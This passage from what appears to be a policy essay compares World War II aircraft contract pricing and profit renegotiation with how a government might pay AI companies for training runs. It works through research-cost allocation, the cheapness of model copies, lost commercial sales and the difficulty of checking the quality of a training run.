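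The 1942 instruction to disregard unreasonable salaries and bonuses could work for AI companies if officials compared total pay with what competitors offered for similar work. The flat wartime limit of $25,000 after tax would be a bad model. An engineer who lost most of their pay because of a government order could move to an AI company not under such an order, leaving the contractor less able to do the government's work.

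### Research that serves several products

Bell's long dispute with the Army was over which contracts should pay for earlier research. An AI company would have this problem all the time, because the same research can improve a chatbot, a programming tool and a model for the military.

Suppose the company spends $1 billion a year on research, and government work brings in 10% of its revenue but uses 40% of its computing. The government would pay $100 million of the research cost if it were divided by revenue, and $400 million if it were divided by computing. Both methods are defensible, but the $300 million difference is twice the fixed fee.

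The wartime cost rules could handle this if the two sides agreed on a method before the contract began, but Bell and the Army had not. Renegotiation handled it less well, because the boards usually relied on how a company split its own costs between government and civilian work. If most of a company's business was civilian, a small change in that split could remove most of the profit under review.

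The company's commercial business can also benefit from the government's run. If the company discovers a cheaper training method during that run, it can use the method in all its later commercial models. A license like the one the government held on Bell's inventions would let the government use the method too, but would not recover any of the company's commercial gain. Neither would a profit cap or a review of government business, since the gain would not appear as profit on the contract.

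### Copies that cost almost nothing

The learning curve made later aircraft cheaper, but each one still needed aluminum, engines and thousands of hours of labor. A second copy of a trained model costs almost nothing to make, though running it costs money because every answer uses computing time.

Profit per copy is a nearly useless measure of whether an AI company charges too much, because the price also has to cover the cost of training. A company that sells access for 40 times the cost of making another copy may still be losing money. TransDigm's markups on spare parts, by contrast, were good evidence of excessive prices.

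The larger danger is that the government pays for the training twice. Suppose a company charges commercial customers $100 for a certain amount of use, of which $40 covers running the model and $60 covers training, research and profit. If the government has already paid $1.65 billion to train a new model, it should pay much closer to $40 than to $100 to use it. However, the price rule in the Defense Production Act would let the company charge $100 if that was its price for comparable orders.

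Officials could pay for the training run under one contract, probably with a fixed fee, and for the use of the finished model under another, as wartime officials did with factories and supplies. Periodic repricing would suit the second contract, because running costs should fall as chips and software improve.

### Sales the company gives up

Computers that are training a government model can't serve other customers. Suppose the $3 billion of equipment would have earned $700 million after running costs in those four months. Under a fixed-fee contract, the government repays $250 million for wear on the equipment, assuming a four-year life, and adds the fee of $150 million. The company receives $400 million, which is $300 million less than the equipment would otherwise have earned. It may also lose some customers permanently.

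None of the main wartime methods repaid companies for lost sales. Allowable costs covered what a company spent, not what it might have earned elsewhere. Under a profit cap, a $300 million payment for lost sales would count as profit, and the government would take back most of it. Renegotiation boards could consider anything that fairness required, so they could have allowed for lost sales, but lost sales were not among the listed factors.

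The modern rule on comparable orders works better here. If the company normally rents the same computers to others, it can charge the government the same rent, which reflects what other customers would have paid. The fee then has to exclude the rent, or the company will profit from the equipment twice. If the company uses its computers only for its own products, someone has to estimate the sales it lost, and the company will have a strong incentive to give a high figure.

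### Where the comparison with aircraft is weakest

For most of the war, aircraft companies had few customers other than the government and its allies, so lost sales mattered little to them, and officials could collect a refund by withholding money from the next payment. Withholding works badly against a company whose business is mostly private. Reviewers might want $800 million back from an AI company that had already received the full price of its training run. If the government owed the company only $200 million on other contracts, officials would have to sue for the remaining $600 million. They could reduce this problem by holding back a large final payment until the review was over, as Representative Case's first amendment would have done in 1942.

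The summer of 1940 is a closer match for AI companies' situation than the years of renegotiation, because aircraft manufacturers could then sell to Britain instead of the US government. An AI company with strong commercial demand has an even better alternative. It may accept a government order out of patriotism or fear of the consequences of refusing, but the fact that companies produced under tight profit limits in 1942–45 is weak evidence that an AI company would do so willingly.

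Quality is also harder to check in AI work than in aircraft. The services could fly an aircraft and measure its speed and range before they accepted it. A company with a fixed price for a training run could save money by ending the run early or doing less safety testing, and the harm might not appear for months. Officials could write tests into the contract, but only for abilities and dangers they already knew how to measure. This is a good argument for paying costs plus a fixed fee on the most uncertain work, even though that gives the company less reason to save.

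The aircraft companies' main complaints in 1940 were about money, so Congress could address them with money. In 2026, Anthropic refused to allow the use of its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A higher fee might have compensated the company for lost business, but it would not have resolved its objection to those uses.
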